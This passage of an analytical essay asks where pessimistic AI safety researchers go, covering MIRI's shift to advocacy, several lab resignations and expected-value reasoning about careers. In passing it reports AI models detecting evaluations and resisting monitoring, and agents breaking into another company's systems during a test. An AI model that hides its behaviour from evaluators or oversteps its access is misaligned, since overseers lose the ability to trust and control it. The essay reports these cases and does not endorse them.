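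Nielsen thinks much alignment work already speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, which slightly supports Piotr's case. If Nielsen is right, Piotr is already doing some harm in his present job, and moving to the lab would add less harm than it seems. But that is a reason for him to leave AI altogether.

The lab's pay also appeals less to Piotr as he becomes more certain of doom. He won't need a pension, and shares he can't sell for several years may never be worth anything to him. The members of Choudhary's imaginary movement are consistent about this, since they stop saving. Someone who expected the world to end in five years might do better to work less. Interesting work is a stronger attraction for Piotr than pay, because he can enjoy it now.

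### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky doesn't think pessimism excuses anyone from caring about the result. He opened his essay "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, by saying humanity won't solve alignment or even try very hard. He conceded that people struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He advised them to stop fixing their hopes on survival, which they probably wouldn't get, and to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

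He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, which is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the odds adds one unit, or "bit". Going from 50% to 67% adds one bit, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the first is a rise of about 17 percentage points and the second only a tenth of a point.

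This scale suits an outcome that depends on many separate efforts. When the chance of survival is very low, no single effort raises it noticeably. But ten projects that each doubled the odds would together raise it from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity would mean survival, but told readers not to count on it.

The definition rules out giving up. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, he is asked whether dignity means accepting certain death and no longer fighting, and he replies that this would do nothing for the log-odds. He also warns against people who defend reckless plans by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, because this lets them dismiss every objection. Piotr similarly uses doom to dismiss the harm his work might do.

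Yudkowsky adds that he sees no point in breaking his moral rules if that won't save the world: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He was thinking of lies and desperate schemes, not lab salaries, but his reasoning also applies to anyone who believes it is wrong to help build something that will kill people. It is less persuasive for Piotr if he judges actions only by their results.

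Yudkowsky is one documented example of how a deep pessimist behaves. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and had partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. In a later question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, someone asked him whether people can keep fighting after they have given up hope. He replied by asking what else there was to do, and said people should pursue their mediocre ideas until the world ends.

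The essay drew more than 500 comments, and readers disagreed about its likely effect. One said that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, that he wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it, and that it would push people into "ineffective doomerism". Another thought "heroism" would have been just as accurate as "dignity" and more encouraging. A third felt he was going crazy seeing how many people had voted for a post that he thought would make nobody happier or more productive. Others worried that the bleak language would put off outsiders whose help the field needed. The date added to the confusion, because the essay ends by teasingly agreeing that it is an April Fool's joke and then partly takes this back.

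Some readers had the opposite reaction. Two said the essay had convinced them that they couldn't leave alignment to the experts and should work on it themselves. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought the essay would help some people but wouldn't recommend its outlook to everyone. One reader with a well-paid job was considering work on preventing catastrophe, unless the chance of success proved to be literally zero. In that case, the reader wrote, "I'll probably go into art or something."

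The last commenter describes what they expect to do if there is no hope at all, and it doesn't involve a lab. But this is one remark by someone who had not yet started safety work. The comments are also a poor guide to who lost hope, because a researcher who read the essay and applied for a capabilities job would have had no reason to post about it.

### What one career is worth

Log-odds show whether an effort helps, but to judge whether it helps enough to justify a sacrifice, we have to convert them into expected lives saved. The starting figures in this example are invented, except for the world population, which is rounded to eight billion.

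Suppose that one career in safety work raises the natural logarithm of the odds of survival by 0.00001. As before, p and q are the chances with and without this person's work, here the chances that humanity survives. For such a small change,

p − q ≈ 0.00001 × p × (1 − p)

Multiplying by eight billion gives the expected number of lives the career saves, 80,000 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance of survival | Expected lives saved by one career |
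|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 7,200 |
| 2% | about 1,570 |
| 0.1% | about 80 |
| One in a million | 0.08 |

When the chance of survival falls from 50% to 2%, the career loses about 92% of its value, which fits Yudkowsky's decision to work hardest when the odds seemed even. That loss is a fair reason to take more holidays or consider a different cause. But the remaining 1,570 lives are still far more than most people could hope to save in any job. The figure falls below one only if the chance of survival is below about one in 80,000, and it excludes people who might be born later.

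In the table, a career shifts the log-odds by the same amount however bad things look. Piotr would reject this assumption because he thinks his own work doesn't shift them at all, which would put a zero in every row.

If doom were certain and safety work could save nobody, capabilities work that brought the end forward by one hour would still take an hour from each of eight billion people. Together they would lose about 910,000 years of life, or about 11,400 lifetimes of 80 years. Bringing the end forward by a third of a second would take about one such lifetime.

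One person could be responsible for an hour. If 5,000 equally useful researchers set the pace of AI, each accounts for one five-thousandth of a year's progress, or about an hour and three-quarters. Most of that might happen without Piotr, because the lab would hire someone else or because researchers get in each other's way. If only a tenth of it depends on him, a year of his work brings the end forward by about ten and a half minutes, and people lose a total of 160,000 years of life.

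His real effect might be smaller. If a shortage of chips limits progress, for example, one more researcher may hardly speed it up. He might also argue that faster progress brings new medicines sooner. But if his work brings both the medicines and the catastrophe forward by ten minutes, people get no extra time with the medicines and live ten minutes less. And if doom isn't quite certain, safety researchers and governments also have ten minutes less to act.

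### The beliefs and values the argument needs

Piotr can still defend taking the job if he believes that he has no influence on either the outcome or the timing. This belief is about his own job, so he can't establish it from an estimate of AI risk. It could be roughly true if the job is minor, but it is harder to believe if the lab badly wants Piotr in particular.

He can also defend it if he gives very little weight to other people. If the job is worth as much to him as ten extra years of his own life, and he does the 160,000 years of damage, he comes out ahead only if he counts a year of a stranger's life as less than one sixteen-thousandth of a year of his own. He might get a similar result by refusing to add up tiny losses, because nobody who loses ten minutes has much to complain about. Most people would find that easier to accept for ten minutes than for a year, but a delay of years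 is also the sum of many ten-minute losses.

Choudhary's post shows how easily this reasoning can overlook other people. It compares alignment work to a harsh cancer treatment that raises a patient's chance of survival from 1% to 1.5%, which the patient might sensibly refuse. But the patient is deciding mainly about his own life. Raising the chance of survival by the same half a percentage point for eight billion people would save 40 million lives in expectation.

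Safety researchers who accepted lower pay to protect strangers are among the people least likely to care so little about those strangers that they feel they have nothing to lose. Other researchers do safety work because they like the problems or hope to live a very long time in a good future, and despair could remove most of their reason to stay. The nothing-to-lose argument applies best to this second group, provided they also believe a lab would go just as fast without them.

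## The view that despair sends people to advocacy, other routes or out of the field

Many people do safety work to prevent a disaster, and they still want to prevent it after they stop believing in their own research. That gives them a reason to try something else, even if its odds are poor. Suppose a researcher thinks ten more years of experiments would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and ten years of lobbying would raise it by 0.3. She should lobby, although lobbying will very probably fail too. If she decides that nothing she can do would help, she may drop the problem. Even then she doesn't have to join a lab, because someone who can program can usually earn a good living without building the technology she is afraid of.

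On this view, researchers who lose hope mostly move to advocacy, try a different way of making AI safe, or leave the field. The best-documented example is an organisation, MIRI, which had worked on alignment, on and off, for about twenty years when it announced that the field was very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into this, decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 turned the organisation from capabilities to alignment, which was the first time worry changed its plans.

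MIRI gave this history in a strategy update that its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published in early January 2024. The update also shows that the later change happened slowly. In 2017 MIRI began a new programme of alignment research that relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale, debating with other researchers, and writing up why they were so pessimistic, instead of turning to politics at that point.

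MIRI turned to policy in 2023, and Bourgon gave two reasons. Its hope of a technical solution had fallen further, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Those staff now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. MIRI had also become more hopeful about a political solution. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the most-viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That December, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

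MIRI's leaders had therefore lost hope in their main research programme more than two years before they took up advocacy. Until 2023 they still had more hope for a technical fix than for an international agreement, which they thought governments would find very hard to reach and enforce. Losing hope made them willing to change, but they changed only when another approach began to look more promising. Researchers who lose hope when politicians aren't listening may not turn to advocacy.

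In 2024 MIRI's leaders still weren't hopeful in any ordinary sense. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This view is pessimistic but not despairing, and the imaginary researcher compares experiments with lobbying in the same way.

#### What MIRI took up

MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Its second objective was to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly to support the first, and its third was research.

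At the end of May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that said more bluntly that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It planned to speak to the public, to policymakers and their staff, and to the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security. Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She replied that plenty of other organisations were already doing that, and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI left protests to others, though some of its staff joined them as individuals. It also left others to build demonstrations of alarming AI abilities, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones it would be too late.

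#### What happened to the research

In January 2024 Bourgon said MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand its research team. Stewart (2024) announced a new team in the *April 2024 Newsletter* to work on technical governance, the research that regulators need in order to write and enforce rules on AI. The team had two members and hoped to have between five and eight by the end of the year. Its work would include looking for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies and answering government bodies' requests for comment.

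MIRI's alignment research shrank quickly. In May, MIRI closed its Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered more than $1 million for a dataset that might train models to show more of their inner workings (Harlan, 2024, *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*). MIRI announced in a later newsletter that the agent foundations team would be "parting ways" with it at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. But Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. By December, a member of MIRI's communications staff, replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

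Demski kept doing technical research after MIRI's leaders lost hope in it and stopped paying for it. When he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding, he decided to stop worrying about money for a while and get back to his research. MIRI hired other people to do its communications. Harlan Stewart, who took over the newsletter, had taught mathematics and programming and done research at another organisation. So MIRI's budget moved from research to advocacy much more clearly than its researchers did. Yudkowsky and Soares, who ran MIRI, are the clearest examples of alignment researchers who became campaigners for a halt.

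MIRI has kept to the new strategy. At the end of 2025, it described its governance work as finding detailed ways to halt the development of superintelligence and talking to the policymakers who might use them (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser was short of its $6 million target until one donor gave the remaining $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave another $10 million. An individual researcher who wants to move into advocacy can't count on such donations, which may be one reason people with the same beliefs end up in different jobs.

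#### What critics said

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, added a dissenting note to the January update. She supported a short push on policy but thought that MIRI was better at research than at public argument, and that government scientists and decision-makers at the labs lacked technical evidence strong enough to persuade them. She expected more from influencing the labs than from regulation over the next one to three years. She thought MIRI should have moved its researchers towards work that supports regulation, such as safety standards, and hired more researchers.

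Readers of the update were divided. One thought MIRI had given up on the science too early, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they couldn't let go of the idea of absolute rest. A field can look hopeless to the people in it when they all have the wrong concepts, and then progress very fast once somebody finds the right ones. The reader wanted more people to work out their own approaches and feared that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage them.

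Another critic said that MIRI used to be overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now overconfident that nobody could. The critic put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and thought the chance of disaster was still about 50% if alignment succeeded. Together these give roughly a 75% chance of disaster (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), where disaster includes losing most of the good that the future could hold. The critic thought these odds were more than enough to justify a pause and that MIRI didn't need to claim more. If MIRI were publicly proved wrong, everyone else who wanted a pause might lose credibility too.

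A third reader worried that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, people might stop listening to MIRI whether or not the progress was real. This was reasonable, since the makeshift safety methods did keep working on stronger models into the spring of 2026, but it hasn't stopped large donors from supporting MIRI. A defender answered that MIRI should say what it believes and accept the loss of trust if it is wrong. He added that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

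One person wrote that MIRI had demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. Another also found the announcement demoralising but saw nothing wrong with it, arguing that people should do what they think will work, and not keep up a project they don't believe in so that others will try it. On another forum where the update was posted, a commenter asked MIRI whether staff it had probably recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could become policy advocates. The case of Demski's team suggests that some couldn't or didn't want to, although MIRI's leaders made that decision, not the researchers alone.

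### People who left the labs

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as a member of the company's safety team who went on to start a research group that forecasts how AI might develop. He has said that he quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He fits the view that people redirect their effort, since he moved from a lab to forecasting and policy, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, his proposal for delaying superintelligence. But he said he had lost confidence in a company, and a person can do that while thinking that the technical problem is solvable.

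Mrinank Sharma is a harder case. He joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, his work there included studying why models flatter their users, building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter in which he referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and said the world was in peril.

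Sharma's letter was much less specific than the warning about AI that newspapers reported. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is approaching "a threshold where our wisdom must grow", and reports that he was writing about several interconnected crises. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked how hard it was to tell what worried him. Sharma also listed his safety projects as successes, which would be odd if he thought safety work was futile. He reportedly planned to study poetry. He counts as a safety researcher who left the field, but nothing in these reports shows that he had despaired of alignment.

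#### Which kind of work Jacob Coxon did

Coxon worked on capabilities for nearly all of his career, although people often describe him as a safety researcher who quit. He specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code before anyone teaches it how to behave, and the clearest example of capabilities work. A former colleague told Hindustan Times, "Jacob is building the brain". He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it was more careful. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he didn't leave.

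The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that he had arranged to switch from training models to researching how to make them safer a week before he resigned, and that the change didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom". Other accounts of his resignation describe him only as a pretraining researcher. If the newspaper is right, he spent about one week of a three-year career on safety. It also credits him as a co-author of OpenAI research on the inner workings of neural networks, which many people would call safety research. Even so, his departure took a worker out of capabilities, the opposite of what the popular claim about despairing safety researchers predicts, and he can't serve as an example for or against that claim.

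He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners sooner or later. He also thought models were becoming harder to monitor, because they often detect when someone is testing them. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

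Coxon was not in despair. *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Dalmacija Danas report that translates much of his announcement into Croatian, includes his statement that he is optimistic about cooperation. He thought that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race. When Hindustan Times asked whether he was a "doomer", he accepted the word if it meant someone who expects people to die "if we don't change what we're doing". His answer implies that action could still make a difference, and he seems to have left partly because he thought resigning would help.

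The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry. In September 2026 it was too early to say what he would do instead.

#### From a lab to its inspectors

Unlike Coxon, Joe Benton worked on safety at Anthropic. He left about two weeks before Coxon did. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was joining METR to assess AI companies from outside. He wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

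Benton is an example of someone who redirected his effort instead of giving up. He thinks that just holding progress at its present speed could be a win, and he is optimistic that people can build the technical tools to do it. But he thinks companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break competition law, and that governments lack the will to act. He doesn't expect governments to find that will while only the companies can see what their best models do, because a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. So he chose a job that might make the labs more transparent. He would have had less reason to leave a well-equipped lab if he had thought the main obstacle was the science.

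Kokotajlo, Coxon and Benton all blamed the companies, or the race between them, more than the difficulty of alignment. The view in this section is about people who lose hope in technical work, and MIRI's leaders fit that description far better than anyone who has recently left a lab.

### Making people more intelligent first

Some pessimists think people might solve alignment if they were smarter. In a note to the January 2024 update, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first and have the enhanced people work on the problem. One method they mention is uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer.

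Enhancing human intelligence is attractive because even a very clever person starts with human desires. Regulators could also judge success more easily, because they can tell whether a treatment has made someone better at solving problems but might not be able to tell when it has become safe to build a superintelligence.

Readers of the update argued about whether any of this could work in time. One said that selecting embryos would take decades or generations, that gene editing wouldn't work within the next few decades, and that the only answer was to slow AI down. Another replied that geneticists already know of enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in an adult would probably be much smaller. One objection to uploading was that whoever owned the server would have total power over the person on it. Someone else thought an uploaded mind would itself be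 a dangerous superintelligence if its owners sped it up and modified it.

Timing is a serious problem for the genetic method. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median guess was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. A child born from an edited embryo in 2025 would then be about seven. Even by the poll's average guess of 14.6 years, the child would be a young teenager. So gene editing in embryos can help with alignment only if governments first stop AI for a generation or so, which gives anyone who believes in the method a strong reason to campaign for a halt now. This may explain why MIRI works on policy although two of its leaders prefer enhancement. A reader who asked whether MIRI would support such research was told that it would probably make more sense to encourage other people to do it.

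Skill in training large models is of little use in advocacy for a halt or in work on human enhancement. A pessimist whose main skill is training models would have to learn a new trade or take a junior position, and some people persuaded by the argument may stay in their current jobs for that reason alone.

### Staying and speaking out

After Coxon resigned, senior people still at Anthropic said publicly that he was right about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, confirmed that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that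 more senior employees were more worried. He said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, went further, putting the risk at 70% unless governments regulated AI or the labs agreed to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal. That makes him a pessimist by almost any threshold, at least about a future without those changes, but he was still doing safety work at a frontier lab.

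These men had lost any confidence that the technical problem was under control, but they stayed and, as far as their statements show, worked only on safety. Their cases fit poorly with both of the views described so far. They also had unusual influence, whereas a junior researcher with the same opinion might worry about her job if she published it.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs took the smaller step of signing a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The Straits Times describes the letter as an appeal to Washington to support a coordinated slowdown and names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among those who signed.

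Most of the signatories were probably not safety researchers. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's rough count had signed, they would have made up less than 30% of the total. Many of the rest presumably do capabilities work or support it. Signing a letter is also easy, particularly when the chief executive has signed it too, and a signature doesn't show how pessimistic the person was. But someone who thought nothing could change the outcome would have had little reason to sign. The letter is some evidence that plenty of worried people inside the labs still hoped governments could help.

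### Whether resigning in protest helps

Besides leaving, Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). In the days that followed, his colleagues, his critics and several chief executives responded to what he had done and disagreed about whether a worried employee does more good by leaving or by staying.

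The obvious argument for leaving is that it draws attention. Coxon was unknown outside his circle, and his announcement had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios the next day. He had also given up money to make it, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. That matters because critics often dismiss the labs' warnings as advertising for how powerful their products are, and people have less reason to believe the same warning from an employee with shares.

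The usual argument for staying is that less conscientious people would replace anyone who left. Benton says many of his friends at the labs feel trapped by this argument, because carrying on may mean taking part in enormous harm. Anthropic as a company reasons in much the same way when it argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to careless competitors. Coxon thought this reasoning had gone too far. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

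The strength of the replacement argument depends on the job. If a less conscientious person replaces a pretraining researcher, they will train much the same model, because the company decides what to train and conscience has little to do with the daily work. If the lab can't find anyone as good, it moves a little more slowly, which is what the protester wanted. So Coxon gave up very little influence over safety. Hubinger would give up much more, because he chooses which dangers a large team studies, and a successor who cared less might choose badly without anyone outside noticing. On these grounds, capabilities workers should be more willing than safety workers to resign in protest, although safety workers are more likely to have thought about it.

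People who leave and people who stay can also support each other. Coxon claimed that the people building AI privately feared it would kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the substance of this from inside Anthropic, which could otherwise have treated it as one young man's opinion. Hubinger might not have written anything that week if Coxon hadn't resigned. Benton had planned to explain his departure later, but says Coxon's announcement made him want to say more at once.

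The effect of the resignation is harder to judge. Hindustan Times reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But the July letter, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's two-week pause in training had all come before the resignation, and the labs' leaders may have been close to saying this anyway. President Trump responded that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. Chinese officials dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

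The publicity also drew criticism. Nonprofit researchers who had warned about AI for years quickly spread Coxon's statements, and some of their organisations have funders with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. People who want AI to develop faster took this as proof of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and asked for advice afterwards. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

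A second or third resignation would probably get less attention than the first, so Coxon's 115 million views are a poor guide to how many the next person would get. But a protest may also slowly influence people who seem to ignore it. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he had taken note when Kokotajlo and other members of OpenAI's safety team left. He stayed in pretraining for about two more years, and it's impossible to say how much their example contributed to his decision to resign.

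### The moves nobody announces

Almost everyone named in this section published a statement or spoke to a journalist, and people who do that are not typical. A researcher who stops believing in safety work and takes a better-paid job training models has good reason to keep quiet about it, unlike one who gives up a salary to warn the public.

This could greatly distort the evidence. Suppose twenty safety researchers lose hope in a year. Twelve take capabilities jobs and say nothing. The other eight go into advocacy, teaching or something else, and four of them explain their decision online. Anyone who followed the news would know of only those four, none of whom went into capabilities work, even though twelve of the twenty did.

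Some of the twelve might not change employers. If The Free Press Journal is right, Coxon moved from training models to safety research inside Anthropic, and that move became news only because he resigned a week later. A researcher who moved from safety research to training models and stayed at the company would not make the news.

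## The view that worried people join capabilities work as a strategy

Other people who fear what AI could do take jobs at frontier labs openly and publish their reasons. They think things are slightly more likely to go well if they work inside a lab than outside one. Some of their reasoning is more than an excuse for a good salary, though critics often dismiss it as one.

Much of this view starts from the belief that nobody will stop companies from building very powerful AI. Someone can believe this without despairing, because they may still expect to improve the odds. In the model with h, s and u, they put h, the chance that governments halt AI, at zero. The chance that AI goes well is then s × u, where s is the chance that researchers find a way of controlling it and u is the chance that developers use that method properly. Mira put these at 10% and 80%, which gives 8%. If she expects that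 joining a lab would raise s by one percentage point, the 8% becomes 8.8%, so she has a reason to join even though she thinks AI will probably go badly.

Mira isn't in despair, because despair includes the belief that one's own effort can't change the outcome, which contradicts her belief that her presence improves it. She may have lost hope in her old research, and that may be why she is looking for a new job, but she has found some hope elsewhere.

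### Someone else will build it anyway

The simplest argument for joining has four steps:

1. Companies will build very powerful AI whether or not I help.
2. If I turn down a job at a lab, the lab will hire somebody nearly as good, so my refusal will hardly slow it down.
3. Taking the job therefore does little harm.
4. Once there, I can do some good that my replacement wouldn't have done.

Without step 4, this is close to Piotr's nothing-to-lose argument. Steps 1 to 3 answer an objection to taking the job, but they don't give a worried person any reason to want it.

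The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He doesn't think cures and economic growth justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge of how to do it safely. He thinks only the possibility that someone else will build it could justify trying. He also warns against using this argument as an excuse when the real motive is to be part of the action.

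The best objection to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway is that "someone else" may be another worried researcher making the same argument. In *What just happened?*, Ngo guesses that the team behind ChatGPT expected others to release something similar if they didn't. But the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and they were using the same excuse. Suppose only three groups can build a certain product this year, and worried people run all three. Each group would achieve little by withdrawing alone, but if all three withdrew, nobody would build the product for a while. Ngo therefore advises people to choose as if they were also deciding for many others, since others may copy them or reason in the same way.

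Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, had a similar argument with a critic in the comments on his retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without him. The critic replied that Schulman was also worried about safety and might have stopped if someone had made the case to him, and wanted examples from organisations that Christiano hadn't influenced. Christiano thought Schulman simply wanted to make useful things.

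Carlsmith's reply to the objection is that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so worried people can't stop AI by all withdrawing together. That is a good reason to doubt that withdrawal would prevent superintelligence, but withdrawal could still delay it if the reckless developers are some way behind.

A person with no hope can believe steps 1 to 3, but believing step 4 requires some hope. The other arguments for joining are mostly attempts to explain what the good in step 4 would be.

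### A careful developer should be in the lead

Anthropic defended loosening its scaling policy by saying that if a careful company paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning supports having a careful company at the front. That argument assumes that somebody will build powerful AI soon, that some developers are more careful than others, and that a leading company can do useful things that a follower or an outsider can't. It also assumes that the company will stay careful when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and that the good it does will outweigh the harm of adding another competitor to the race.

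Carlsmith says a leading company can help by setting an example for the industry, studying frightening behaviour in its own models and publishing the results, and strengthening calls for regulation or a pause. He says it could also assign a large number of AIs to alignment research at the right moment.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was still helping to run the company when he wrote about his fear of what it was building. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he writes that he has often phoned Dario Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he is worried that Amodei keeps being right about how fast AI will improve. Two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Clark wrote that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He compared himself to someone who stares at a pile of clothes in a dark room and is sure it is coming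 to life.

The main objection is that a careful company speeds up the race by joining it. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of going well if a careless company wins and a 20% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance rises from 10% to about 13.3%. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety. If that reduces the overall chance by a quarter, it falls back to 10%. If AI would have only a 12% chance of going well when the careful company wins, a reduction of about 6% is enough to cancel the benefit. So someone who joins for this reason has to believe that the company is a lot more careful than its rivals.

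Ngo thinks Anthropic ignores its founders' part in creating the race. At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, and Ngo believes Amodei did so partly to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

Anthropic later pushed the frontier, and Carlsmith says there is some evidence that early investors thought it had committed not to. He thinks the company's reluctance was genuine, since it took costly steps to hold back, and that giving up a genuine reluctance is different from breaking a promise. Even if that distinction is fair to the people involved, anyone who relies on Anthropic to stay careful under pressure has reason to worry, because the company held back less than people had expected.

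Carlsmith responds to the objection about racing by saying that he feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He concedes that this depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic looks good if most of them would be training models for a less careful company, but much less good if they would be doing safety research in universities and government.

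This argument works only for someone who is quite hopeful about the science as well as the company. Suppose a careful winner would raise u, the chance that developers use a good method properly, from 10% to 50%. If s is 80%, as Tom thinks, the chance that AI goes well rises from 8% to 40%. If s is 1%, it rises only from 0.1% to 0.5%, because even a very careful company can't use a method that nobody has found.

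### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith sets out the case against his own decision in unusual detail. He writes that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's whole future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also says that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic or its competitors try to build superintelligence yet.

He had spent much of the previous year working out what he considers the most promising plan for alignment, and this made him more pessimistic. The plan is to get lucky and not need rapid scientific advances to control a superintelligence, or else to rely on AIs to make huge discoveries quickly. People would hardly understand these AIs and would struggle to check their work, and some of the AIs might be working against them.

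Carlsmith still thinks he can help. His job is to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He accepts that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that disobey such a document, but he thinks obedient AIs could also cause disasters by doing exactly what it asks. He also thinks the document could matter in other ways, such as by making it harder for people to use AI to seize power.

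He answers other objections with varying confidence. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks some people do good work inside harmful organisations. To those who say worried people should campaign from outside for a halt, he replies that labs can help that cause by sharing credible evidence of danger. He has no real answer to the complaint that too much safety talent is already at Anthropic, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

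Some readers weren't persuaded. One thought the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested Carlsmith could do more good by promoting an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently.

It's unclear whether he is a pessimist, since a double-digit risk could be 10% or 90%. It's also unclear whether he does capabilities work. His job could make Claude both safer and more useful, so it would probably fall into the class that Anthropic called "alignment capabilities". But his case does show that someone can think the plans for superintelligence are inadequate, become gloomier by studying them, and join a frontier lab because he hopes to help.

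### Safety research needs the strongest models

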